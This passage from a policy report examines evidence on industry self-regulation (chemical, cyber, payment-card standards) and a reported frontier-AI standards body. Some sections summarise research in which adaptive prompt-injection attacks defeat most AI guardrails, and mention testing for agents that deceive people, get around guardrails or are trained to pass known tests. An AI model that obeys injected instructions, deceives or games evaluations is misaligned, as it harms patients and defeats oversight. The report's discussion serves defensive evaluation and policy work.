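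None of the four cases involves sellers quietly agreeing to pass costs to their customers, but such an agreement would probably never reach a court.

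## Whether industry-written standards have reduced harm

To find out whether standards usually make people safer, researchers have to compare the amount of harm in organisations that follow a standard with the amount in similar ones that don't. Some of the most thorough studies of this kind concern Responsible Care, a programme the American chemical industry wrote for itself.

### The chemical industry's pledge

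The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade group, created Responsible Care in October 1989. Public opinion of the industry had fallen sharply during the 1980s, partly because an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices.

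The codes specified what a company should do, but not what results it should achieve. The pollution code required continuing reductions in waste without specifying how much, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members called the programme's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled nobody in the programme's first decade.

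King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether trade association members cut their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They could compare the two groups because US factories above a certain size must report their toxic chemical releases to the government, members or not. The study covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous each is, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

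Members did not improve faster than non-members, and in the simpler analysis they improved more slowly. That difference was no longer statistically significant in a second analysis, which compared each company before and after it joined. But the second analysis relied entirely on the few companies that joined or left during the period.

After 1990, companies outside the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme began cutting their toxicity-weighted emissions faster, while members continued at about their old pace. A simple before-and-after comparison would have missed this difference and made the programme look like a success, because the industry as a whole cut these emissions by nearly half over the decade. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped mainly by drawing attention to the companies outside it.

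These results are harder to interpret because members already reported more pollution than similar companies when the programme began, before its codes could have had any effect. Perhaps the worst polluters joined for protection, or members reported their emissions more honestly.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this problem with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for influences that would make a company more likely to join but would not directly change pollution at the plant they were studying. For example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, which would make its Louisiana plant a member too. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so an increase of that size would cancel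 about four years of reductions.

The size of that increase is uncertain. In an earlier draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found an increase in only some versions of the analysis, where it was 7–9% for air pollution per employee. Their method also assumes that when a company learns to cut pollution at one plant, it doesn't use the same technique at its others. The evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made pollution worse.

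### Accidents and outside auditors

Responsible Care also had safety codes, and the same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a better result there. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital, and estimated that membership prevented about three a year for every 100 member plants, a reduction of 69%.

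| | Accidents per 100 plants a year |
|---|---|
| Non-members, actual | 1.12 |
| Members, actual | 1.59 |
| Members, according to the model | 1.32 |
| Members if they had not joined, according to the model | 4.31 |

Members had more accidents than non-members. The programme looks effective only if member plants would otherwise have had almost four times as many accidents as the rest of the industry. That could be true, since dangerous plants have more reason to join, but it is a large difference to infer from a statistical model. The estimated reduction in accidents was significant only at the 10% level, and the effect on fatal accidents was not significant. A different method, matching members with similar non-members, gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

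The programme could still plausibly have reduced accidents but not pollution, because an explosion costs a company money straight away and managers can prevent some explosions just by paying more attention to safety. Cutting pollution often means rebuilding part of a plant, which may save the company nothing. If this explanation is right, a voluntary standard works best against harm that its members already have a reason to avoid, which for AI vendors means failures that lose them sales.

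The industry responded to criticism by adding outside checks. In *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, a 2002 Duke Chronicle article, a defender of the programme said it now had a "modernized management system" and a security programme with third-party verification. From 2005, every member needed a certificate from an outside auditor.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found that this change had no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. The change should have helped if self-assessment had been the main weakness, though both studies could have missed small effects. A likely reason for the disappointing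 results is that a company's procedures can pass an audit while the plant emits as much as before.

King and Lenox argued that a programme like this needs both penalties and informed outsiders. They contrasted it with the nuclear industry's self-regulator, which had the backing of a government agency.

### Certificates for good management

Studies of ISO's management-system standards are more encouraging. These standards also mostly require procedures, but a company normally has to pass an outside audit to be certified. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) found that US facilities certified to ISO 14001, the environmental standard, reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. The study tried to correct for companies choosing whether to apply.

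*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies, half of which had adopted the quality standard ISO 9001. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales and payrolls grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. A standard can therefore benefit the companies that adopt it without doing much for the safety of the people they affect.

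A certificate for managing information security doesn't guarantee basic protection. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) includes a survey of 53 British organisations that held ISO 27001, the main information security management standard, but not Cyber Essentials. Cyber Essentials is a government-backed certificate for five basic security controls, and 42% of these organisations (about 22) said they met only some of the five. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, and the survey didn't ask whether they had suffered more attacks. But ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, belongs to the same family as ISO 27001, so a hospital shouldn't assume that a vendor certified to it has every basic control.

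### Insurance claims and Cyber Essentials

The British government launched Cyber Essentials, a security certification scheme, in 2014. Its five controls are firewalls, secure settings, limits on who can access what, protection against malicious software, and prompt security updates. For the basic certificate, an organisation answers questions about its systems and an assessor reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the systems. Because the government backs the controls, good results would show that a security standard can work, but not that vendors can be trusted to write one.

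The most striking results come from insurance. Pye Tait Consulting cites figures for 2022 in which organisations with Cyber Essentials certification made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same cyber policy. The NCSC, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, later put the reduction at 92%, using data from the company that provides the free insurance that comes with certification. In the October 2024 speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the cyber security minister, Feryal Clark, said this figure could "prove" that the scheme improves security.

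A lower claim rate among certified organisations wouldn't prove that certification reduces harm, because careful organisations are more likely to get certified. Suppose that each year 1% of careful organisations and 5% of careless ones make a claim, and that certification has no effect. The table compares 1,000 certified organisations, most of them careful, with 1,000 uncertified ones, most of them careless.

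| | Certified | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| Careful organisations | 900 | 200 |
| Their claims | 9 | 2 |
| Careless organisations | 100 | 800 |
| Their claims | 5 | 40 |
| Total claims | 14 | 42 |

The certified group makes two-thirds fewer claims, even though the certificate did nothing. Giving both groups the same insurance policy doesn't solve this problem.

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviews 18 studies of security controls in real organisations. In one study, 69% of ransomware victims that used multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those that didn't. An extra login step does nothing to restore locked files, so the more likely explanation is that organisations with this control were better prepared in general, for instance because they kept good backups.

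Selection can also make a useful control look harmful. A hospital that attackers often target may buy more protection and still suffer more incidents than a clinic they ignore. Woods and Böhme warn in *SoK* that simple statistical comparisons in this field produce spurious results.

Selection bias is less of a problem for organisations that had little choice about certification. In Pye Tait Consulting's survey, 35% said they first got certified mainly because government contracts required it. Comparing their claims before and after that requirement with those of similar companies that don't do government work would be more convincing than the 92% figure.

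The evaluation surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never been certified. It didn't measure attacks, because they are infrequent and organisations may not want to disclose them. Among the holders, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. But the uncertified organisations were about as confident in their own security, so confidence is a poor measure of protection. Only 8% of the holders had noticed fewer incidents since they began using the scheme to manage their suppliers' risks, and 57% found it too difficult to judge whether incidents had changed.

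Another widely cited figure comes from Such and colleagues, who checked four imaginary small networks on paper against 200 real software flaws. The five controls fully or partly dealt with 98.5% of the 137 relevant flaws. Woods and Seymour object that the exercise assumed prompt updates and chose flaws at random, whereas attackers choose the ones that work best for them. Only about 5% of known flaws are ever used in attacks.

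The wealth manager St. James's Place required Cyber Essentials Plus of more than 2,800 independent businesses that sell its products, and reports about 80% fewer security incidents since 2023, according to IASME, the company that runs the scheme. Every business had to comply, so the drop can't be explained by careful businesses choosing to certify. The sanction was potentially severe, since they all depend on the St. James's Place brand. But St. James's Place also ran training events and webinars, and there is no comparison group. The programme certified more than 1,600 businesses in six months, and comparing those that went first with those still waiting would have separated the effect of certification from events that affected everyone.

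Cyber Essentials probably prevents some common attacks. Woods and Seymour found that reducing the number of ways into a network and installing updates quickly were consistently the two most effective measures, and the scheme requires both. (Both authors have ties to Coalition, an insurer whose claims data they include.) But the true benefit is probably well below 80% or 92%, and few organisations receive it. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that less than 1% of eligible organisations had a certificate in February 2024.

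Woods and Seymour also conclude that how an organisation uses a control matters more than whether it has one. A Microsoft study found that multi-factor authentication cut the risk of an account being compromised by 99%. But the insurance broker Marsh compared eleven controls across whole companies and found that multi-factor authentication was associated with the smallest reduction in claims. This may be because some companies left certain accounts unprotected or faced more capable attackers. Differences in how organisations use a control are a problem for any yes-or-no checklist, including Los Angeles County's.

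### Payment cards and the compliance that disappears

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) has had stronger sanctions than Responsible Care. Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB combined their separate security rules into this standard in 2004 and set up a council to maintain it in 2006. Shops and payment processors do most of the work of complying and pay for it. If a shop loses card data after breaking the rules, the card companies can fine its bank, which usually passes the fine on to the shop. The shop may also have to pay for fraud and replacement cards.

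The card companies that wrote the standard put most of its costs on others. In 2007 the US National Retail Federation complained that the card companies' procedures made shops keep card numbers for many months in case a customer disputed a payment. It argued that shops would be safer if they didn't have to store the numbers at all. Retailers have an interest in cheaper rules, but the argument was reasonable because the card companies could have removed part of the risk by changing their procedures.

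The usual evidence for PCI DSS comes from investigations after breaches. In 2015 Verizon, which both assesses companies against the standard and investigates breaches, reported that none of the breached companies it had examined in ten years was fully compliant when it was breached. It later reported that only 27.9% of companies were fully compliant in 2019 when it checked them between annual assessments. If compliance gave no protection and that share was typical, about 28 of every 100 breached companies should have been compliant, so finding none seems impressive.

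But investigators examine a breached company much more closely than an assessor examines an ordinary one, and they already know that something went wrong. If every breached company is later judged noncompliant, no breach can count as evidence against the standard. Heartland Payment Systems, a US processor, passed its assessment in 2008 and announced an enormous breach in January 2009. Visa then removed it from the list of compliant companies. Target passed in September 2013, about two months before thieves began stealing some 40 million card numbers from its stores.

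The sanctions add to this problem because, although they give shops a good reason to take security seriously, they also give card companies a financial reason to find a breached shop at fault. A fairer test would use companies' last assessments before any breach, and count how many that passed and how many that failed later lost data. Even then, researchers would have to allow for company size, because large companies are more attractive to thieves and can better afford compliance.

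### What anyone has measured for AI

No one yet knows whether organisations that follow AI security guidance suffer fewer incidents. There has been little time to find out, because ISO published its AI management standard only in December 2023, and the OWASP and CoSAI guidance on agents is newer still. Researchers also lack the kind of data that made the chemical studies possible, which relied on a list of members and on pollution reports from both members and non-members. CoSAI doesn't certify anyone, so it's hard to know who follows its advice. There is also no public register of AI agent failures in hospitals comparable to the one for toxic chemicals.

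Tests of guardrails provide some evidence, though not about harm to patients. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested twelve defences against prompt injection and similar attacks, including filters that companies offer and designs from academic papers. The designers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, more than 90% of the attacks succeeded against most of the defences.

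The original tests had mostly used fixed collections of attacks, the same weakness Woods and Seymour found in the 98.5% figure for Cyber Essentials. A vendor can truthfully advertise a high score on such a collection, but the score covers only attacks that someone has already written down.

The new tests are also limited because the attackers were experts, some of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with far more skill and patience than most criminals. A guardrail that fails against them may still stop careless attempts. The results also don't show how much damage an attack could do if the agent had narrow permissions.

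Hospitals also need to know how often a guardrail blocks harmless messages. Suppose a hospital receives 10,000 faxes a month, ten of them malicious, and its guardrail stops 99% of the malicious ones and 1% of the rest. It would catch nearly all ten but also hold up about 100 genuine faxes, perhaps including urgent prescriptions. If staff began approving held faxes without reading them, the guardrail would offer little protection.

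A hospital group or insurer that planned to require a set of controls could make a good outcome study feasible by introducing them in stages. It would choose by lottery which hospitals started this year and which started next year, so that careful hospitals couldn't all end up in the first group. Every hospital would report the same kinds of events, such as an agent placing an order, sending a message or changing a record when it should not have. Independent reviewers would also need to check a sample of logs from both groups without knowing which group each log came from. Otherwise the new controls might appear to cause incidents, because hospitals with better logs notice more of them.

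The main difficulty is finding enough hospitals to study. Suppose attackers get past the guardrails at 10% of hospitals a year without the new controls and at 5% with them. By the usual statistical standards, a study would need about 430 hospitals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If hospitals noticed only half of the attacks, it would need about 900 in each group.

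Few hospital groups are that large, so the study should also include planned tests. Independent testers could send a few hundred simulated attacks to a copy of each hospital's system containing made-up patient records, and count how often the agent did something forbidden. A few dozen hospitals would be enough to produce useful results, because each would supply hundreds of observations. Researchers could also compare hospitals that use the same control with different settings.

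The study should count every wrong dose or altered record, whether or not an attacker caused it. CoSAI's scope leaves out errors the model makes by itself, and a hospital that spends its budget on keeping attackers out may have less left for catching those errors. If successful attacks fell while ordinary mistakes rose, patients could be no safer even if the controls passed every security test.

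## Industry self-regulators and the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) polices American stockbrokers, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects American nuclear power stations. Both are self-regulatory organisations, which are industry-funded bodies that write and enforce rules for their members. They have had much more power over their members than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a self-regulator for developers of the most capable AI models, modelled on FINRA and tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

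### How FINRA polices brokers

FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. It licenses brokers, writes and enforces their rules, monitors the markets for manipulation and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). It oversees about 3,300 firms and more than 600,000 people. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to belong, so a broker who dislikes the rules can't leave and keep trading.

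When FINRA wants a new rule, it files a draft with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the markets. The SEC publishes the draft, takes comments from anyone, and approves or rejects it. FINRA's own examiners inspect the firms, and its lawyers bring cases before panels that can fine, suspend or expel a member. The member can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. In 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million for failings that included outages and misleading information.

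Industry also has a minority on FINRA's board, whereas sellers have a large majority on CoSAI's. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that FINRA's public governors must outnumber those from industry, but that critics still worry about "composition drift", in which public governors acquire conflicts of interest of their own.

FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary histories, so outsiders can partly measure its results. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, used these histories and found that about 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and that these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. About half of offenders lost their jobs, but 44% of those found another in the industry within a year. FINRA evidently catches many offenders but lets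 many of them keep working. The study can't show how much misconduct there would be without FINRA.

FINRA's worst known failure was its handling of Allen Stanford, who sold about $7 billion of fraudulent certificates of deposit. At least five sources warned FINRA or its predecessor between 2003 and 2005, but staff doubted they had authority over the certificates and didn't pursue the warnings properly. The SEC had suspected Stanford since 1997 and was also slow to act, so public oversight doesn't guarantee a prompt response either.

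Small brokers complain about the cost of compliance. FINRA had about 5,000 member firms when it began in 2007 and has about a third fewer today, though mergers, the financial crisis and cheap online trading also closed many firms.

Courts have limited what FINRA can do without the SEC. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped it from expelling Alpine Securities, a member firm, through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case. Expulsion is FINRA's strongest penalty, and the judges thought Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that a private body can't hold such power unsupervised.

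### Peer inspection at nuclear plants

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year, partly because they expected another accident at any plant to threaten all of them. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

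INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team, which includes engineers on loan from other plants, spends about two weeks watching operators work and checking equipment. INPO then scores the plant from 1 to 5 and shares the scores with the industry's chief executives, so a poorly run company loses face among its peers. The company can also pay higher premiums, because the industry's mutual insurer requires INPO membership and takes the scores into account when setting them.

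The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a government agency, licenses the plants and can close them. Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, shows how much this power matters. INPO criticised the plant's management for years without getting enough change. The NRC shut the plant in March 1987 after learning that operators had slept on duty. Early in 1988 INPO's president sent the owner a scathing letter about its management, and the company's two top executives soon left. INPO's criticism had its greatest effect after the NRC had stopped the plant from earning money.

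American reactors have become much more reliable since INPO began. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor per year in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000, while output rose from under 60% of capacity to almost 90%. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, and owners profit when a reactor runs without interruption. Researchers could compare members of Responsible Care with non-members, but they can't do the same for INPO because every US operator joined.

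INPO can also miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel on top of the reactor. Only a lining less than a centimetre thick was still holding in the coolant. The leak had gone on for years, and neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it.

Critics of INPO object mainly to its secrecy. It doesn't publish its plant scores or inspection reports, and in 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold reports that INPO had given it in confidence. INPO argues that operators speak more freely when their admissions stay private. That is plausible, but the secrecy leaves people who live near a plant unable to check what inspectors found.

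INPO's method would be hard to copy in AI. Nuclear utilities mostly served separate regions in the 1980s, so a utility gave away little by letting another company's engineer inspect its plant. A Google engineer who inspected an unreleased OpenAI model would learn a direct competitor's secrets.

### From Hassabis's essay to a plan without Washington

In June 2026 the US government intervened twice against advanced AI models with little warning. Its export controls led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and it asked OpenAI to change a third before release. Both companies called the interventions excessive, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (Claims Journal, 2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. By early July the government was negotiating voluntary release standards with the companies, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary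 standards for new models* (Stan, 2026).

The heads of the three leading laboratories all wanted outside testing but disagreed about who should be in charge. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares their proposals:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a model from the first day.
- Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted an industry-funded body like FINRA, with federal oversight.
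- Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an international forum under American leadership, like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Hassabis gave the most detail about how a self-regulator would work. In his July essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he proposed that the new body set benchmarks and treat any model above them as "Frontier-class". Developers would at first submit such models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for agents that deceive people or try to get around guardrails. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

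Hassabis would let developers help write the first tests, but wants the body to build secret tests later so that companies can't train their models to pass them. The board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. That is a weaker promise than FINRA's, because the board could still have an industry majority.

Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. Its anonymous sources said the new regulator would report to the SEC, but Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, describes the Treasury's version as reporting to a Treasury official. The difference matters legally because, as Fortune (2026) points out, no federal agency besides the SEC has clear legal power to delegate authority to self-regulators and supervise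 them. Congress might therefore have to act before another agency could take on that role. The SEC, however, has little experience of testing software for biological threats.

The White House plan stalled, for reasons that remain disputed. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, cites anonymous sources who say that public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia stopped a draft executive order. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says only that the order lacked support inside the administration. Both accounts could be true. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, also mentions a report that Zuckerberg advised President Trump against an industry standards body. The evidence about Nvidia is weaker. Huang's remarks in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and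 Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) attack predictions that AI will destroy humanity, but a person can reject those predictions and still accept safety tests.

According to the same anonymous account, the White House then told the three laboratories to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported, also from anonymous sources, that the laboratories were already in discussions, which had begun before Amodei publicly called on 12 September for joint work on testing and auditing. Three days later, OpenAI confirmed on the record that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body.

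Almost all the more specific details come from unnamed people. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. According to 李's summary, SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, specify how companies should carry out their existing safety promises, and accredit independent auditors.

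The working group was also discussing possible leaders for SAFA, including former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, two former White House advisers, and, as scientific adviser, Beth Barnes, who founded METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The group hadn't yet approached some of these people. A respected chief executive might make SAFA more independent, but only if the companies couldn't easily remove that person.

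Meanwhile, the government settled for a voluntary White House accord, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Its four points centre on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Meta's and Nvidia's signatures suggest that they could accept audits in principle, whatever they thought of a new body run by their competitors.

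### SAFA beside its models

The SAFA column describes the plan as anonymous sources gave it in September, and the companies may have changed it since.

| Feature | FINRA | INPO | SAFA (reported) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for almost all brokers who serve the public | Voluntary, but every US nuclear operator belongs | Undecided; Meta and many open-model developers probably outside the first round |
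| Money | Member fees | Member dues | Unknown; Hassabis proposed mostly industry money |
| Board | Public governors outnumber industry | Mostly executives of member companies | Unknown |
| Who approves the rules | The SEC, after public comment | INPO | Unknown; no government approval planned |
| Who checks members | FINRA's examiners | INPO staff and engineers from other plants | Outside testers and accredited auditors; SAFA's own role undecided |
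| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Low scores, peer pressure, dearer insurance | Unknown |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then the courts | Mostly internal | Unknown |
| Public regulator behind it | The SEC | The NRC | None planned |
| What the public can see | Rules and disciplinary records | Very little about individual plants | Unknown |

SAFA resembles FINRA mainly in being private and covering an industry's leading companies. Without compulsory membership, public approval of rules or the power to expel firms from the market, it would lack most of what makes FINRA effective. It also has no equivalent of INPO's insurer. The government's AI testing centre, CAISI, already tests some models, but the working group hadn't decided how SAFA would divide the work with it.

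SAFA would also cover only part of what a hospital needs to know. Its tests might show that a model often obeys hidden instructions, but not whether the company that built an agent with that model gave the agent access to every patient's chart.

### Speed, and the freedom to leave

The case for starting without the government is strongest if dangerous models will arrive before Congress acts. An agency like the aviation regulator would need a law, a budget and staff who could earn far more at the companies they would inspect. The three laboratories already have the money, the computers and many of the specialists. A flawed test from them next spring could be more useful than a better government test in 2029.

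Joint rules could also let companies test carefully without falling behind their rivals, which no company can ensure alone. For example, if careful testing takes a month, a laboratory that tests alone gives its rivals a month's lead, but nobody loses ground if they all test. In *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026), Google DeepMind and Anthropic make a similar argument about avoiding a "race to the bottom", though they describe industry practices that develop alongside government oversight.

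This only works while every important company stays a member. A broker who leaves FINRA has to stop serving the public, but a laboratory that left SAFA could apparently release its model the next day. If the three founders paid equal shares, a company that quit after a bad test result would also cut the budget by a third. The other two could criticise it publicly, and some customers might care, but a company would be most tempted to leave when it had the most to gain from an early release.

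Testers' access to models is a related weakness. Nguyen and colleagues point out that companies now decide, one release at a time, whether to let outsiders test their models, and do so under confidentiality agreements. They compare companies that fund their own evaluators with banks that paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. A SAFA tester who wanted to be invited back would have a similar reason to be lenient.

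Hassabis suggests that his proposed body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the danger required it. Government supervision would also help here, because without it an agreement among three competitors to delay their products could violate the antitrust rules that apply to standards bodies.

### Who would count as "frontier"

Smaller companies fear that the largest ones will write rules that only they can afford. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted the need for guardrails and said the dispute was over who writes them and "whose interests the rules are protecting". Cohere competes with all three companies, but the economic logic is sound because a fixed cost such as a safety review burdens the smallest firms most.

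Hassabis answers part of this objection by exempting every model below the frontier, which would cover most start-ups and universities. That protects small developers until one of them builds a model good enough to threaten the leaders, at which point it faces the full cost of compliance at once. It therefore matters a great deal who sets the threshold. A benchmark for dangerous abilities would be better justified than one for general ability, which could bring in a rival's harmless model.

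Exemption might also hurt companies commercially. Hassabis expects the label "Frontier Lab" to carry "significant prestige". If hospitals and banks began to ask for models that SAFA had reviewed, exempt developers outside it would lose sales. Open membership on equal terms would reduce this problem, but the working group hadn't settled the terms.

Hassabis would have laboratories work with the standards body to fix critical flaws that appear after release. This would be harder for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI can change a model on its own computers, but an open-weight developer can't recall copies that thousands of people already have. Supporters of testing can fairly argue that this makes checks before release more important for open models. Open-weight developers should still have a say in rules that fit their products badly, and the reported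 plan leaves their role unclear. Hassabis's July proposal would give them a better guarantee, because it includes a place on the board for open-source representatives.

### Whether self-regulation delays the law

A self-regulator can do good work and still leave the public worse off if legislators treat it as a reason to delay legislation. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace ...*, argues that such bodies could be part of AI regulation but never all of it. He also warns against a system that favours a few established companies and their investors. According to 李, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, the laboratories' existing association, said more bluntly that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating a new organisation.

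There are signs of this in Washington, where the White House reportedly made agreement among the companies a condition for doing more, and then accepted voluntary commitments. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord a positive step in many ways and a path towards self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions open. The administration might have passed no binding rules anyway, so their absence can't be blamed entirely on SAFA.

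Self-regulation can also lay the groundwork for law. Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues that the EU's AI Act copied much of its structure from the internal safety systems that companies had already built. Hassabis wants his voluntary tests to become compulsory once they work. In Britain, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out plans to work with companies on practices that could later inform formal standards, without imposing requirements itself.

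This route gives the companies a large first-mover advantage, because officials will probably start from the tests and definitions that SAFA already uses. Publishing SAFA's rejected proposals along with its rules would help legislators see which safeguards the companies had considered too expensive. But full openness may be impossible. Nguyen and colleagues note that test results could be dangerous, and that a body with access to every laboratory's unreleased models would be a major target for spies. They also expect allied governments to hesitate to accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards.

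### An independent board on the accounting model

Gadinis accepts that the companies can't credibly judge themselves, but he distrusts a federal AI regulator too. As he describes it, a Supreme Court decision in June 2026 left the president in control of every federal agency except the Federal Reserve. A president could then dismiss an AI regulator who blocked a favoured company's model, or order the regulator to block a critic's model. He proposes that a private board write the standards and separate auditors check whether each laboratory follows them.

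His model is international accounting. The profession's organisations set up a committee in 1973, which he calls "a club". The SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules until the committee changed. In 2001 a new board took over, whose members worked full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation that they didn't control. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the system's governing body, but the regulators don't write the rules. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

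This design deals with the conflict of interest better than any reported feature of SAFA. An engineer who has left Google for a long, secure term on the board has less reason to protect Google's next release. Nguyen and colleagues would go further and bar AI companies from funding the writing of standards, while letting them pay for shared testing equipment.

Accounting also shows the limits of an independent board. In October 2008, European governments pressed the international board to let banks avoid reporting some of their losses, and the board changed the rule within days without its usual consultation. In auditing, Arthur Andersen approved Enron's misleading accounts while earning more from advising the company than from auditing it. In 2002, after Enron collapsed, Congress replaced American auditors' self-regulation with a public oversight board.

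Companies follow accounting standards mainly because the law requires it. A listed company has to publish audited accounts, and the SEC can act against one that doesn't. The committee also wanted the SEC to recognize its rules, and the SEC could refuse until the committee reformed. California now requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, which gives auditors something to check. But no federal agency has yet offered SAFA legal recognition in return for an independent board, so the three companies have little to lose by keeping control.

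## Safeguards for standards in safety-critical uses

A hospital about to write a CoSAI document into a contract lacks the leverage the SEC had over the accountants, so it depends on safeguards in the drafting process and on its own checks. Standards bodies and regulators have used most of these safeguards for decades, and the safeguards' weaknesses are fairly well known.

### Limits on seats

In 1898 the International Association for Testing Materials decided to divide its committees almost equally between producers and consumers. It couldn't force anyone to use its standards, so it needed both sides to want them. *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, 2021) traces many later balance rules to this policy.

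The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private body that accredits US standards developers, has the best-known modern rule for balancing committees. No interest category should hold more than one-third of the seats on a committee that votes on safety-related standards, or a majority on any other committee. ANSI (2025) tells developers to consider at least three categories: producers, users and a general-interest group.

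The one-third limit stops sellers from passing a standard by themselves. It can also stop them from blocking one. Under ANSI's example of a voting rule, a text passes if two-thirds of those voting approve. On a committee of 44, for instance, 14 sellers who all voted no would lose if the other 30 members voted yes, but they would block the text if three of those 30 missed the vote.

The limit isn't strict. ANSI calls it the "historical" criterion and can approve a different formula. A committee that exceeds it has to look for members from underrepresented groups, but may not find them. ANSI tests whether one group dominated the work only if someone complains in writing, and its council accepts that a balanced committee can still be dominated. A limit on committee seats also wouldn't have stopped the steel companies' 230 recruits, who voted at a meeting open to the association's whole membership.

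ISO rejects fixed quotas because technical fields differ too much, but it still asks national bodies to guard against dominance. The IETF has no balance rule and relies on letting anyone take part. Baron and colleagues consider the IETF's process effective, though one of them, Contreras, has served as its lawyer. Openness also does little for a hospital that can't spare an engineer to take part.

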